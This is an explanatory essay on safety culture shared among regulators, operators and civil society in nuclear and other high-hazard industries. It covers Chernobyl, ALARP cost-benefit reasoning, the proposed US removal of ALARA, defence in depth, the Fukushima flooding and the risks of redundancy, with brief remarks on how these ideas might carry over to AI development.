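# Shared safety culture among regulators, operators and civil society in high-hazard industries, and its transfer to AI development

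## What safety culture is and who would have to share it

Safety culture is the set of values, assumptions and habits that determine how much attention a group gives to safety when other aims, such as output or cost, compete with it. The term comes from nuclear power, and most industries where a mistake can kill many people at once now use it. In those industries, the operator (the organisation that runs a hazardous facility and is legally responsible for it) is one of several parties with a say in safety. A public regulator licenses and inspects the facility, expert bodies check the calculations, and residents and campaign groups question all of them.

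These parties often appeal to the same principles, most commonly optimisation and defence in depth. Optimisation means comparing protective options and choosing the one that lowers risk as far as is reasonable given its costs and side effects. Defence in depth means using several successive protections so that the failure of one does not cause harm. It is much less clear whether the parties mean the same thing by these principles, or whether the public would be safer if they did. The same questions now apply to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models and could borrow both principles.

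### From Chernobyl to a definition

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during an electrical test. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine that was running down could power essential systems until the emergency diesel generators took over. Electrical specialists had planned the test, and the people involved presumed that it would not affect the reactor's safety. They went ahead without formal approval from the station's safety group. During the night the operators pulled most of the control rods out of the core and switched off automatic shutdown systems that would have interrupted the test.

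Four months later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, brought more than 500 experts to Vienna to hear the Soviet account. INSAG, the agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, summarized the conclusions in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). INSAG called for proper review and approval of formal procedures and said plants must supplement them with a "nuclear safety culture", a phrase it did not define.

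The definition followed five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists know as INSAG-4. It describes safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" through which nuclear plant safety issues, "as an overriding priority", receive "the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG chose these words to cover both how staff think and the framework of duties, training and rewards that managers build around them. The last phrase also means that attention should match importance, so a leaking valve in the cooling circuit warrants more attention than a leaking tap in the canteen.

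The INSAG-4 definition describes a good safety culture. Read literally, it implies that an organisation that neglects safety has no safety culture. Most later writers treat culture as something every group has, whether good or bad, as does the definition at the head of this section.

Soon afterwards, INSAG revised its view of Chernobyl in a way that suggests a safety culture must be shared beyond the operating crew. In 1986 it had accepted a Soviet account that put almost all the blame on the crew. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), it conceded that some of the acts it had listed as violations had broken no rules. It also reported that the dangerous flaw in the control rods had been discovered in 1983 at Ignalina, another Soviet plant with the same type of reactor, and that nobody had corrected it. Even a more careful crew at Chernobyl would therefore have had faulty rods. INSAG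 still thought the crew's critical actions were "most ill judged", but it now found deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations".

INSAG-4 is written mainly for organisations in the nuclear industry. Pidgeon (1998), cited in the British rail safety body RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, defines safety culture more broadly, as a set of meanings that people build up together and use to make sense of "the hazards of the world". This definition doesn't require an employer, so a village next to a waste store can have a safety culture, and it may differ sharply from that of the store's workers.

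Applying the idea of safety culture across several groups extends it beyond its usual meaning. *Measuring Safety Culture in the Disaster Resilient Society Context* (2024) notes that the many definitions all refer to thinking, feeling and acting about safety "from within a group". Operators, regulators and protesters do not obviously form one group. European researchers and activists who work on radioactive waste have nonetheless tried to apply the idea across such groups. In *Shared Culture for Safety and Security*, Mraz (2023) describes a project from 2015 to 2017 in which regulators, expert bodies and civil society looked for a common denominator "beyond the limits of nuclear organisations".

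### Culture, climate and the written system

People often confuse safety culture with safety management systems and safety climate, which are easier to observe. A safety management system is the set of written policies, procedures and assigned duties that an organisation uses to plan and control its safety work. Safety climate is what people say about safety in their organisation at one moment, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire.

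INSAG-4 includes a self-examination question about what a maintenance worker would do if a step in a written procedure looked like a mistake. Suppose that a technician is refitting a valve, the reactor cannot restart until the job is done, and step 14 gives a tightening force that seems far too high. Under the management system, the technician must stop, report the step and wait for a corrected version. In last spring's climate survey, nine in ten technicians ticked "I would always stop the job". The culture shows in whether the technician phones the supervisor or quietly uses the force that worked last time. It also shows in whether the supervisor thanks the technician for the call or sighs at it, because other technicians will hear about that reaction.

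An auditor can read a safety rule in an afternoon and a consultant can run a survey in a week, but finding out how people act in practice takes much longer. Rolina's *From Nuclear Safety Culture to Railway Safety Culture* explains the difficulty with a scheme that the IAEA took from the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein. Schein distinguished between artefacts, which a visitor can see and hear, espoused values, which members profess, and basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they seldom notice them. A safety policy on the wall is an artefact, and "safety is a priority" is an espoused value. The unwritten belief that a good technician does not hold up a restart would be a basic assumption.

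Rolina also gives the definition that the European Union Agency for Railways uses, in which safety culture is the interaction between the requirements of the management system, how people make sense of them, and what they actually do. On this view the written system is one part of the culture, so a plant can copy another plant's manual and still operate quite differently.

### The parties

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, INSAG broadened its focus from individual plants to national safety systems. Its *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*, published by the IAEA in 2017, divides such a system into a strong industry, a strong regulator and strong "stakeholders", a category that includes neighbours, campaign groups, the media and parliament. Others have gone further and called civil society a fourth pillar of safety. Four parties matter most in asking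 who shares what.

| Party | Duty in law | Information | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Prime responsibility for the safety of the facility | The fullest: design files, daily measurements, near misses | Revenue, licence and reputation, and the health of its own staff |
| Regulator | To license, inspect and sanction operators | What operators must report and what inspectors find | Its authority and public trust; it loses no income when a plant stops |
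| Technical safety organisation | Varies by country; typically to assess and advise, without power to give orders | Its own calculations and research, plus the files it receives | Its name for competent and independent judgement |
| Civil society | None for the plant's safety; it holds rights to information and participation | What law or goodwill makes public, local knowledge, sometimes its own experts | Health, homes and livelihoods nearby |

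The operator keeps its legal responsibility when it shares a safety culture with others, and INSAG has insisted on this from the start. In INSAG-4, it told regulators to recognise that primary responsibility rests with the operator and to avoid rules so prescriptive that they unduly restrict the operator. The 2017 report explains why in a passage on suppliers: if the operator does not lead, responsibility spreads out until "no single entity feels responsible".

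The regulator also has its own culture. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of the OECD group of industrial countries, set up a working group of senior regulators on this subject. According to NEA's *Safety culture*, the group focuses on how the regulator's own culture and the "wider interconnected system" around it affect safety.

People outside a plant know less about it than those who run it, but they are no less exposed to the harm. INSAG conceded that the public generally lacks the technical background to judge a reactor's safety, but argued that the obligation to explain is still valuable because engineers and officials who must justify themselves at a public meeting pay closer attention beforehand. That only works if outsiders can get the facts. European Union law obliges member states to give the public opportunities to take part in decisions on radioactive waste, but campaigners complain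 in the Joint Project's *NGO Statement amendment Nuclear Waste Directive* (2026) that some waste companies, especially private ones, fall outside freedom-of-information law and can decline to answer questions. Lack of money is another obstacle, since a residents' committee without an engineer will struggle to tell whether anyone is following the principles it endorses. In *Radioactive waste management*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of the Union, urges governments to use available funding so that local groups can take part independently.

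### Three levels of sharing

INSAG expected everyone in the nuclear business to agree with its account of safety culture and to respond, "But this is what we do already". It did not find this reassuring. Such agreement is easy to give, so it helps to separate three levels of agreement. Parties agree in words when they endorse the same stated principle. They agree in interpretation when they understand the principle the same way and so would give the same answer about a given case. They agree in action when they make the same choice in a situation where following the principle requires a sacrifice.

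A hypothetical decision shows how far apart the levels can be. Inspectors find a crack in a cooling pipe at one reactor, and a second reactor has an identical pipe. The second reactor's next planned shutdown is five months away, and the operator would lose three weeks of output by inspecting the pipe sooner. Engineers estimate that a crack in the second pipe, if there is one, would take about a year to reach the limit in the licence, but they cannot rule out four months.

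All four parties have signed the statement "safety comes before production", but they interpret it differently, even though none of them has behaved badly. The operator, the regulator and the technical safety organisation take it to mean acting on the pessimistic estimate and stopping the reactor before the four months are up. The residents' committee takes it to mean stopping the reactor today, because nobody knows whether the pipe is sound.

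The fourth month falls in January, during a cold spell, when electricity prices are at their peak. The operator asks to keep running for one more month, until the planned shutdown, and points out that the pessimistic figure was always unlikely. The regulator refuses. Until that week, an outsider who compared the two organisations' policies, or interviewed their engineers about hypothetical cracks, would have found them in full agreement.

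The operator may have a reasonable argument, since inspectors absorb some radiation during an early shutdown and a power shortage in January also harms people. But the operator knew all this in September and raised it only when faced with the shutdown. An observer should look for that timing. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, on the website nuclearsafety.info, reproduces Schein's advice to look for conflicts between what people do and the values they profess, and then to ask what is driving the behaviour.

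Each level needs its own kind of evidence, and the questions in INSAG-4's appendix cover all three. Whether the company has issued a safety policy statement is about words, and a reviewer can answer it by checking for the document. Whether staff can cite examples that illustrate the policy's meaning is about interpretation, and a reviewer has to talk to them to find out. Whether there are actual cases in which a candidate's attitude to safety helped to decide a promotion is about action, and a reviewer can answer it only from records of real decisions.

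### Why sharing could help, and why it could harm

The simplest benefit of a shared safety culture is a common language. When an inspector asks how a plant would cope with losing its first line of protection, an operator who thinks in the same terms knows which analysis to produce, and a residents' committee that knows the terms can notice if the analysis is missing. Shared principles also let the weaker parties hold the stronger ones to their word. INSAG's 2017 model depends on this kind of mutual checking. If the industry fails in its duty, the regulator can stop its operations, and if both fail, the public can apply political pressure. Each step requires one party to recognise another's failure, which is hard without some common idea of success.

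A shared safety culture may also give the parties the same blind spots. Suppose the operator's reviewers and the regulator's reviewers each miss one serious flaw in ten. If they err independently, both will miss about one in a hundred. If they trained at the same schools, use the same computer model and rely on the same assumption about earthquakes, they may miss the same flaws, and the second review adds almost nothing. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for an event or flaw that disables several protections at once. INSAG applied the idea to institutions in 2017, with Fukushima in mind. In that case, organisations had shared a basic assumption that Japanese plants were safe and had tended not to challenge it.

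The parties can share an aim, or a rule for handling uncertain estimates, and each remain free to conclude that a particular plant is unsafe, but they lose that freedom if they share a belief that the plant is safe. In practice, shared aims and rules are hard to separate from shared beliefs about a plant, because people bring both with them when they move between organisations. Civil society faces a similar risk. Campaigners who have spent two years drafting principles with an operator will understand its reasoning better, and may find it harder to say in public that the operator is wrong.

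In 1991, INSAG said that regulators and operators should have relations that are "open and co-operative" but keep the "formality and separateness" that suit their different accountabilities. It did not say how much of each they should have. Its appendix includes a question about what proportion of a regulator's technical experts have practical experience of operating or designing plants, but gives no figure for the right proportion. INSAG plainly saw such experience as a source of competence and mutual respect, though it is also the most direct way an operator's assumptions could reach the regulator.

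## Engineering reasoning: how safety options are weighed against each other

The assumptions that operators and regulators share are easiest to see when engineers choose between safety measures, because they then have to put figures on how likely an accident is and how much to spend on preventing it. The general method for choosing is optimisation, which British law makes a duty by requiring operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

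### The legal test

The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a coal mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The mine owner had to weigh the size of the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could leave a measure out only by showing that these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost should count for less as the risk grows.

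The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Great Britain, still bases its guidance to inspectors on this judgment. It interprets gross disproportion as a bias towards safety that also compensates for some of the imprecision in the estimates. The paper *ALARP* explains that ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a safety improvement only if the cost is no greater than the benefits, whereas gross disproportion can require an operator to pay substantially more than the benefits are worth.

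### From a list of options to a decision

Suppose a leak from a solvent tank at a chemical plant could explode and kill 20 people, most of them in the houses across the road. The operator's engineers begin by listing everything that might reduce the risk, including an automatic shut-off valve, extra gas detectors, a less flammable solvent, and a wall around the tank to contain spills. They should include measures they expect to reject, because a measure left off the list won't be compared with the others.

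Operators next screen the list of options against the law and good practice, meaning the standards and guidance that HSE accepts for that kind of hazard. If the guidance calls for a containment wall, the operator builds one. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an operator cannot use a cost-benefit calculation to depart from good practice unless the alternative is unequivocally at least as effective. Nor can the operator use one to override a statutory duty or justify an intolerable risk, a category that HSE discusses in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*.

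The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) thinks it probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what an operator does with good practice, because the people who established the practice have already weighed the risks and costs. It also warns that a practice can be universal in an industry without being good. An inspector who came from that industry may find this hard to notice.

For measures that good practice does not settle, the engineers estimate how often the accident would happen with and without each one, and who would be harmed. HSE asks them to consider hypothetical people, such as a child who is always at home in the nearest house. It also asks them to assess the whole system together, because an operator that split the tank's hazard into ten small ones and tested each measure against only one could make every measure look like poor value.

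The engineers then add up the costs of installation, training, maintenance and lost output, and subtract whatever the measure saves. HSE wants the same standard for every firm, so it does not accept lack of money as a reason to omit a measure. If a measure requires a shutdown, HSE expects the operator to consider doing the work during planned maintenance. Side effects also matter. For example, the less flammable solvent might be more toxic to the staff who handle it.

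The operator must choose the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. HSE will not accept a less protective option merely because it is much cheaper.

Finally, the engineers record the options, the estimates and the reason for each rejection. At some hazardous sites, this record goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. HSE can reject a safety case that falls short. Later engineers can also use the record to reconsider rejected measures, because new technology may make some of them reasonably practicable.

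### How much an operator has to spend

When the engineers need a figure, they can estimate the most that the duty would make the operator spend on a measure:

justified spending = disproportion factor × yearly accident frequency removed × deaths per accident × value of preventing a death × years of operation

The disproportion factor is how many pounds an operator must be willing to spend for each pound of benefit. The value of preventing a death is a price for small reductions in risk across many people. If that value is £2 million, removing a one-in-a-million chance of death from each of a million people is worth £2 per person.

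In the solvent example, suppose the explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 20 people, and the plant will run for another 25 years. At £2 million per death prevented, eliminating the risk is worth £400 a year, or £10,000 over the plant's life. A disproportion factor of 10 raises the spending limit to £100,000.

The shut-off valve would remove 90% of the risk for £60,000. This is below the £90,000 limit for a 90% reduction, so the operator must fit the valve, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs more than six times its £9,000 benefit. The extra gas detectors would remove a further 5% of the risk for another £40,000. This is above the £5,000 limit for a 5% reduction, so the operator need not install them.

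The answer can depend on the starting point engineers use for comparison. HSE usually compares options with the present situation. On that basis, the valve and detectors together cost £100,000 against a limit of £95,000, so the package still fails. If the detectors cost £30,000, the package would cost £90,000 and pass, even though the detectors alone would still cost six times their own limit.

The round figure of £2 million is close to the official one. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated on 13 November 2026, puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, made up of £1,694,000 in human cost and £570,000 in financial costs such as lost output and healthcare. HSE's checklist for ALARP decisions still gives a 2003 value of £1,336,800, doubled for deaths from cancer. Pipeline operators have their own guide, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis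 to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), and revised its value in January 2026, seven years after the first edition.

HSE's checklist uses the example of an explosion with the same frequency, death toll and plant lifetime, but it also counts 340 injured people. The injuries make up more than a quarter of the £9,283 total benefit, so a calculation that includes only deaths can understate a measure's benefit. HSE multiplies the total benefit by 10 and concludes that it might be reasonable to spend around £93,000 to eliminate the risk.

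The choice of factor has the least settled basis. HSE has no algorithm for it and leaves operators to argue each case. As a starting point, its nuclear inspectors used figures from HSE's submission to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Changing one assumption at a time in the solvent example gives these limits:

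| Assumption changed | Limit for the valve (cost £60,000) | Limit for the detectors (cost £40,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | £90,000 | £5,000 |
| Value per death of £1,336,800 (2003) | £60,156 | £3,342 |
| Value per death of £2,264,000 (2025 prices) | £101,880 | £5,660 |
| Disproportion factor of 3 | £27,000 | £1,500 |
| Accident frequency of 1 in 200,000 a year | £45,000 | £2,500 |
| Accident frequency of 3 in 100,000 a year | £270,000 | £15,000 |

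The decision to reject the detectors is fairly robust, since the accident would have to be eight times as likely before the limit reached their cost. The decision to fit the valve depends more on the assumptions. With the 2003 value, the valve's cost is only £156 below the limit, and if the people at risk were workers and the operator used a factor of 3, it would clearly exceed the limit. Two engineers could therefore follow the same method in good faith and disagree about whether the law requires the valve.

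### What the sum leaves out

Engineers cannot observe a solvent tank for 100,000 years, so they estimate the frequency of a rare accident from failure rates, models and judgement. HSE notes that uncertainty is generally greatest for the least likely and most severe events, and it therefore asks operators to vary their inputs and see whether the result changes. Some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more. If an operator has not used the pessimistic value, and a measure exceeds the limit by less than that factor, HSE does not regard the result as a compelling reason to leave the measure out. Some campaigners would start from the uncertainty and invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that serious but uncertain harm justifies protective action before the evidence is complete.

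The multiplication also treats 20 deaths in one explosion like 20 separate deaths. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of killing 20 people gives the same result as a chance of 1 in 5,000 of killing one. HSE believes that society is more averse to the single large accident and wants operators to take this into account when judging gross disproportion. Operators can do this in the formula only through the disproportion factor.

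A total can also hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. HSE gives the example of scaffold fans, the sloping screens that stop falling objects from hitting passers-by. Scaffolders have to work at height to put them up. HSE tells the employer to treat the scaffolders' falls as a separate hazard and reduce that risk too. If the remaining danger to the scaffolders is greater than the danger to the public, the employer should not use the fans. An employer that only offset one group's deaths against the other's might never look for a safer way to put up the fans.

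Transfers to later generations are harder to handle. Analysts usually discount future costs and benefits, counting them for less the further away they are. HSE allows a rate of no more than 1.5% a year for health and safety benefits and expects at least 3.5% for costs, which favours safety. Even so, at a steady 1.5%, preventing a death a century from now counts for about £450,000 today instead of £2 million. HSE uses lower rates for effects more than 30 years away and is wary of results that depend on discounting over more than 50 years, but radioactive waste remains dangerous for far longer.

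The people most exposed to a hazard have little say in these figures. HSE publishes the value of preventing a death, the operator estimates the frequency and argues for a disproportion factor, and an inspector judges the result, with the courts as the final authority. HSE excludes costs that fall on anyone other than the operator. If the safest layout for the solvent plant meant closing the village's direct road to town, the residents' longer journeys would not count as a cost. This rule makes it harder for operators to reject safety measures, but residents might reasonably want to be consulted about the closure.

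### Does ALARP drive spending on trivial risks?

Critics of nuclear regulation in Britain complain that the duty has become a pursuit of zero risk. Liversedge reports in *A new path for nuclear* that John Fingleton, who led a government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation, found a "culture of extreme risk aversion" and wrote that regulators often make costly decisions out of proportion to the risk. The government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations.

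Kelvin Williams, an occupational hygiene consultant at the Hinkley Point C construction site, told Liversedge that specifications there often require very smooth concrete, even in underground areas that house no precision equipment. Workers grind the concrete to get this finish, which exposes them to silica dust, noise and vibration. If Williams is right that many of these surfaces do not need the finish, the requirement costs money and harms workers without improving nuclear safety.

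Under HSE's guidance, operators need to consider only reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, rarely need explicit calculations for everyday hazards, and should match the depth of analysis to the risk. They may count only the costs necessary to reduce the risk, with "no gold plating". The cost-benefit formula also sets low spending limits for small risks. For a measure that would remove a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of killing one person, the limit over 25 years is £5, or £50 with a factor of 10.

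The concrete specification looks more like a failure to use the method than a result of it. Williams told Liversedge that a team could spend weeks trying to find out who wrote the specification and why, because it was some 30 years old and its author had left. Without a record of the reasons, engineers could not show that the finish was unnecessary, and following the rule was quicker than challenging it. Fingleton attributes much of the risk aversion to fear of delay, for example from judicial review. Kevin Bampton, who heads the British Occupational Hygiene Society, blames a shortage of staff at the regulator, which he says responds harshly to faults because it has no time to discuss them.

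These explanations do not rule out ALARP as a partial cause of overspending. A disproportion factor of 10 intentionally requires spending far more than the estimated benefit, and a cautious operator has good reason to overspend when nobody can say exactly when disproportion becomes gross. A British agreement in 2025–26 addresses how to apply the duty proportionately.

### Radiation doses and the American rule

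In radiation protection, optimisation means keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. According to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*, the International Commission on Radiological Protection and the American nuclear agencies developed this rule between the 1960s and the 1980s. It rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in direct proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. If so, a worker who stays below the legal dose limit still runs some risk, and it makes sense to keep reducing the dose until further reductions are no longer worth the effort.

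Suppose a crew can replace a pump in two ways, both within the radiation dose limit, but one halves the crew's dose and takes an extra day to plan. The limit alone permits either method, but ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") requires the lower dose unless the extra day is unreasonable. British employers have a similar duty under 2017 regulations, which use the word "practicable" instead of "achievable". In *Application of ALARP cost-benefit analysis to hospital-based radiation protection*, Kotre used HSE-style calculations to estimate the most that hospital X-ray departments could reasonably spend on reducing dose.

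American nuclear regulation relies more on fixed requirements than British regulation does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, aims for "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", while British operators must keep asking what else is reasonably practicable. The American rules on radiation doses do include a continuing duty like the British one, to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), but the NRC now proposes to remove it.

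The change began on 23 May 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300 as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to consider "determinate radiation limits" instead. The Department of Energy acted before the NRC and removed ALARA from its own regulations. According to the American Institute of Physics, those regulations cover the department's reactors and some that contractors run, including those in its pilot programme.

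In July 2026 the NRC published a proposal to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which fixed dose thresholds determine what protective steps a facility must take. The NRC mainly argues that ALARA is too subjective, which leads to overcautious assessments and allows inconsistent enforcement. It estimates the change would save the industry about $9.53 million a year. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the exposure standards for workers and the public were not changing and that "we're just removing the ambiguity".

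Nieh's description is incomplete. The numerical dose limits would stay, but the proposal would let workers exceed certain annual limits if their doses stay within a multi-year limit, and it would allow case-by-case exceptions to the public limits. The scientific argument is also awkward, because the NRC would keep the linear no-threshold model, in which risk rises with every dose. *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, notes that the NRC would apply the model more narrowly. But if risk does rise with every dose, there is still a reason to reduce doses below the limit, as *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, from the campaign group Union of Concerned Scientists, points out.

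The NRC replies that its limits are already well below the levels associated with health effects. Its complaint about subjectivity is also partly justified, because the solvent example depended heavily on a factor that nobody can specify precisely. But fixed thresholds still require judgement, which the regulator exercises once, when it sets them. They also give a plant that could cheaply do better less reason to try. The change probably would not speed up construction much either. The nuclear engineer Katy Huff argued in the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026) that weakening the rules without new research would not do so.

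ALARA still applied to NRC licensees in early December 2026 because the commission had not issued a final radiation rule. The executive order had set a deadline of 23 November, which NRC officials said in March they would meet (American Nuclear Society, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September, the planned date for the radiation rule was 17 February 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). The first major reactor rule that the NRC completed under the order concerned test data from government demonstration reactors (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

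The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that the NRC expects current licensees to comply with the proposed rule already and would not require them to change anything. If the rule becomes final, existing plants could keep their ALARA programmes and continue reducing doses below the limits, but an inspector could no longer cite ALARA against a plant that stopped.

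## Engineering reasoning: how layers of protection work and fail together

The estimates behind an ALARP decision may be wrong, and any measure an operator chooses may fail. Defence in depth is meant to keep people safe when either happens.

### Five levels and four barriers

The standard account, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) by the IAEA's advisory group INSAG, divides a nuclear plant's protections into five levels. Each level acts when the one before it fails. A fault in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor shows how the levels work.

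Level 1 is meant to prevent faults. Designers choose a tough steel and make the pipe stronger than their calculations require, and the operator inspects the welds. Level 2 catches small departures from normal running. If the pipe starts to leak, instruments detect the loss of pressure, and control systems add water or reduce power while the reactor is still well inside its safety limits.

Level 3 deals with accidents that the designers planned for. If the pipe breaks, the reactor shuts down automatically and emergency pumps inject water. ASN, then the French nuclear regulator, explains in its report on 2024 that designers must also assume the most damaging failure of a single component in the emergency equipment. That is why these systems have at least two independent channels.

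Level 4 begins when the emergency systems fail too and the core may melt. Staff then use whatever still works, for example by feeding the steam generators from any source of fresh water. They may also release pressure from the containment building through filters. Level 5 covers a serious release of radioactive material. Public authorities control the food supply and tell people nearby to shelter or leave.

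The levels are the design work, equipment and actions that keep the physical barriers around radioactive material intact, or limit the harm if those barriers break. They are easy to confuse with the barriers themselves. A water-cooled reactor typically has four barriers: the solid fuel, the metal cladding around it, the reactor vessel with its cooling pipes, and the containment building. The emergency pumps in Level 3, for instance, stop the cladding from overheating. Without cooling, a reactor would soon lose more than one barrier, because the heat that melts the fuel also destroys the cladding and can eventually threaten the containment.

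INSAG wanted to keep a failure at one level from ever spreading to the next, and it called the independence of the levels a key element of this. It accepted that independence is sometimes impossible. No separate system could cope with a reactor vessel that suddenly burst, so designers have to make that event extremely unlikely through their choice of materials, extra strength and regular inspection.

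### What independence is worth

Suppose four layers of protection each fail one time in ten when a plant needs them. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. A fifth such layer would reduce it to 1 in 100,000.

Engineers also use this multiplication to prove that a system is reliable. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that the American aviation regulator wants safety-critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, and no laboratory can run a test for that long. Manufacturers instead measure how often each component fails and multiply the results. This proof holds only if the components fail independently.

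The beta-factor model is a simple way to relax that assumption. It divides each layer's failures into those with a cause of their own and those with a cause that disables every layer at once. If Q is the chance that one layer fails, β is the fraction of its failures that come from shared causes, and n is the number of layers, then approximately:

chance that all layers fail = β × Q + ((1 − β) × Q)ⁿ

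If each layer's probability of failure, Q, is 0.1 and a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the probability that all four layers fail is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09⁴ = 0.0101, or about 1 in 100. This is about 100 times the probability with independent layers.

| Layers | Independent | 10% of failures shared | 1% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 93 |
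| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 508 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 99 | 1 in 912 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 991 |

When 10% of failures have a shared cause, a fifth layer barely helps, and adding more cannot bring the risk below 1 in 100. Reducing that share to 1% cuts the risk with the original four layers to about a ninth. The same arithmetic applies to pumps, human reviewers and the layered safeguards around an AI model.

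The model works best for similar components, such as two pumps of the same make, because engineers can search operating records for failures that affected both. Such failures are rare, so estimates of β are uncertain even for these components. The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every component, whereas a real flood might spare one of four pumps. For layers as different as an emergency pump and an evacuation plan, the figures can only illustrate how much the results depend on β.

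### The flood at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and all three shut down automatically. Their fuel still needed cooling, because radioactive decay continues to produce heat after a shutdown. The earthquake had cut off power from the grid, so the emergency diesel generators started, as designed.

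The tsunami reached the plant about 50 minutes later. The operator, TEPCO, had prepared for water about 6 metres above sea level. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was at 10 metres, and the water rose to roughly 14 metres. It disabled the seawater pumps on the shore that cooled the reactors and most of the diesel generators. It also flooded the basements of the turbine buildings, which held many of the generators and electrical switchboards. Units 1 to 4 lost all their alternating current.

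Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, which left the operators with no working instruments. Unit 1 lost its cooling almost immediately, and its core began to melt that evening. Unit 3 still had battery power, and pumps driven by steam from the reactor cooled it until early on 13 March. A similar pump at Unit 2 ran without control until 14 March. All three cores melted, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in three of the reactor buildings.

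The same disaster also damaged the last two levels. At Level 4, staff tried to open vents by hand and inject water from fire engines, and they took batteries out of cars to power the instruments. At Level 5, the emergency centre a few kilometres away had lost power and most of its communications, and its staff had to abandon it as radiation rose.

Most of the backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi depended on the same seawater pumps, stood in the same low rooms and relied on the same estimate of the highest wave, so they were less redundant than they looked on a diagram. Units 2 and 4 each had a second, air-cooled generator in another building. The tsunami did not reach those generators, but it flooded the switchboards that connected them to the reactors. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 and its switchboard kept working, and they supplied power to Units 5 and 6 until staff had brought both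 reactors safely under control.

INSAG had described this danger 15 years earlier, in a 1996 IAEA report that gives flooding as an example of a hazard that could cause an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud, three engineers at the French operator EDF, argue in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation* (2017) that Fukushima "confirmed the merits" of defence in depth. Operators have an interest in that conclusion, but it is reasonable because the plant lacked the independence between levels that the principle requires. According to SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024), the IAEA's revised design requirements reflect lessons from the accident, including the independence of levels.

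### How an extra layer can reduce safety

An extra layer of protection may do harm even if the layer itself is sound. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had prompted calls for more guards at American nuclear sites. He warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, and his reasons also apply to safety.

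Redundancy can make a system less safe, partly because every new part brings its own faults and new links to the other parts. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of aircraft engines. To illustrate it with simple figures, Downer assumes that an aircraft can fly on one engine, that each engine fails on one flight in ten, and that one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft would then crash on about 2.8% of flights with two engines and 3.9% with four. Boeing used more realistic figures and still concluded that its 777 was safer with two.

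Sagan also argued that people, unlike pumps, know when they have a backup and may take less care because of it. Don Norman describes a possible case in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because workers had installed switches upside down. Norman guesses that the number of reviewers was part of the problem.

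Finally, an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had two rubber rings to seal in hot gas at a critical joint. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might stop the first ring from sealing. By Sagan's account, four senior managers at the manufacturer had supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle exploded. Other writers put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's gradual acceptance of warning signs.

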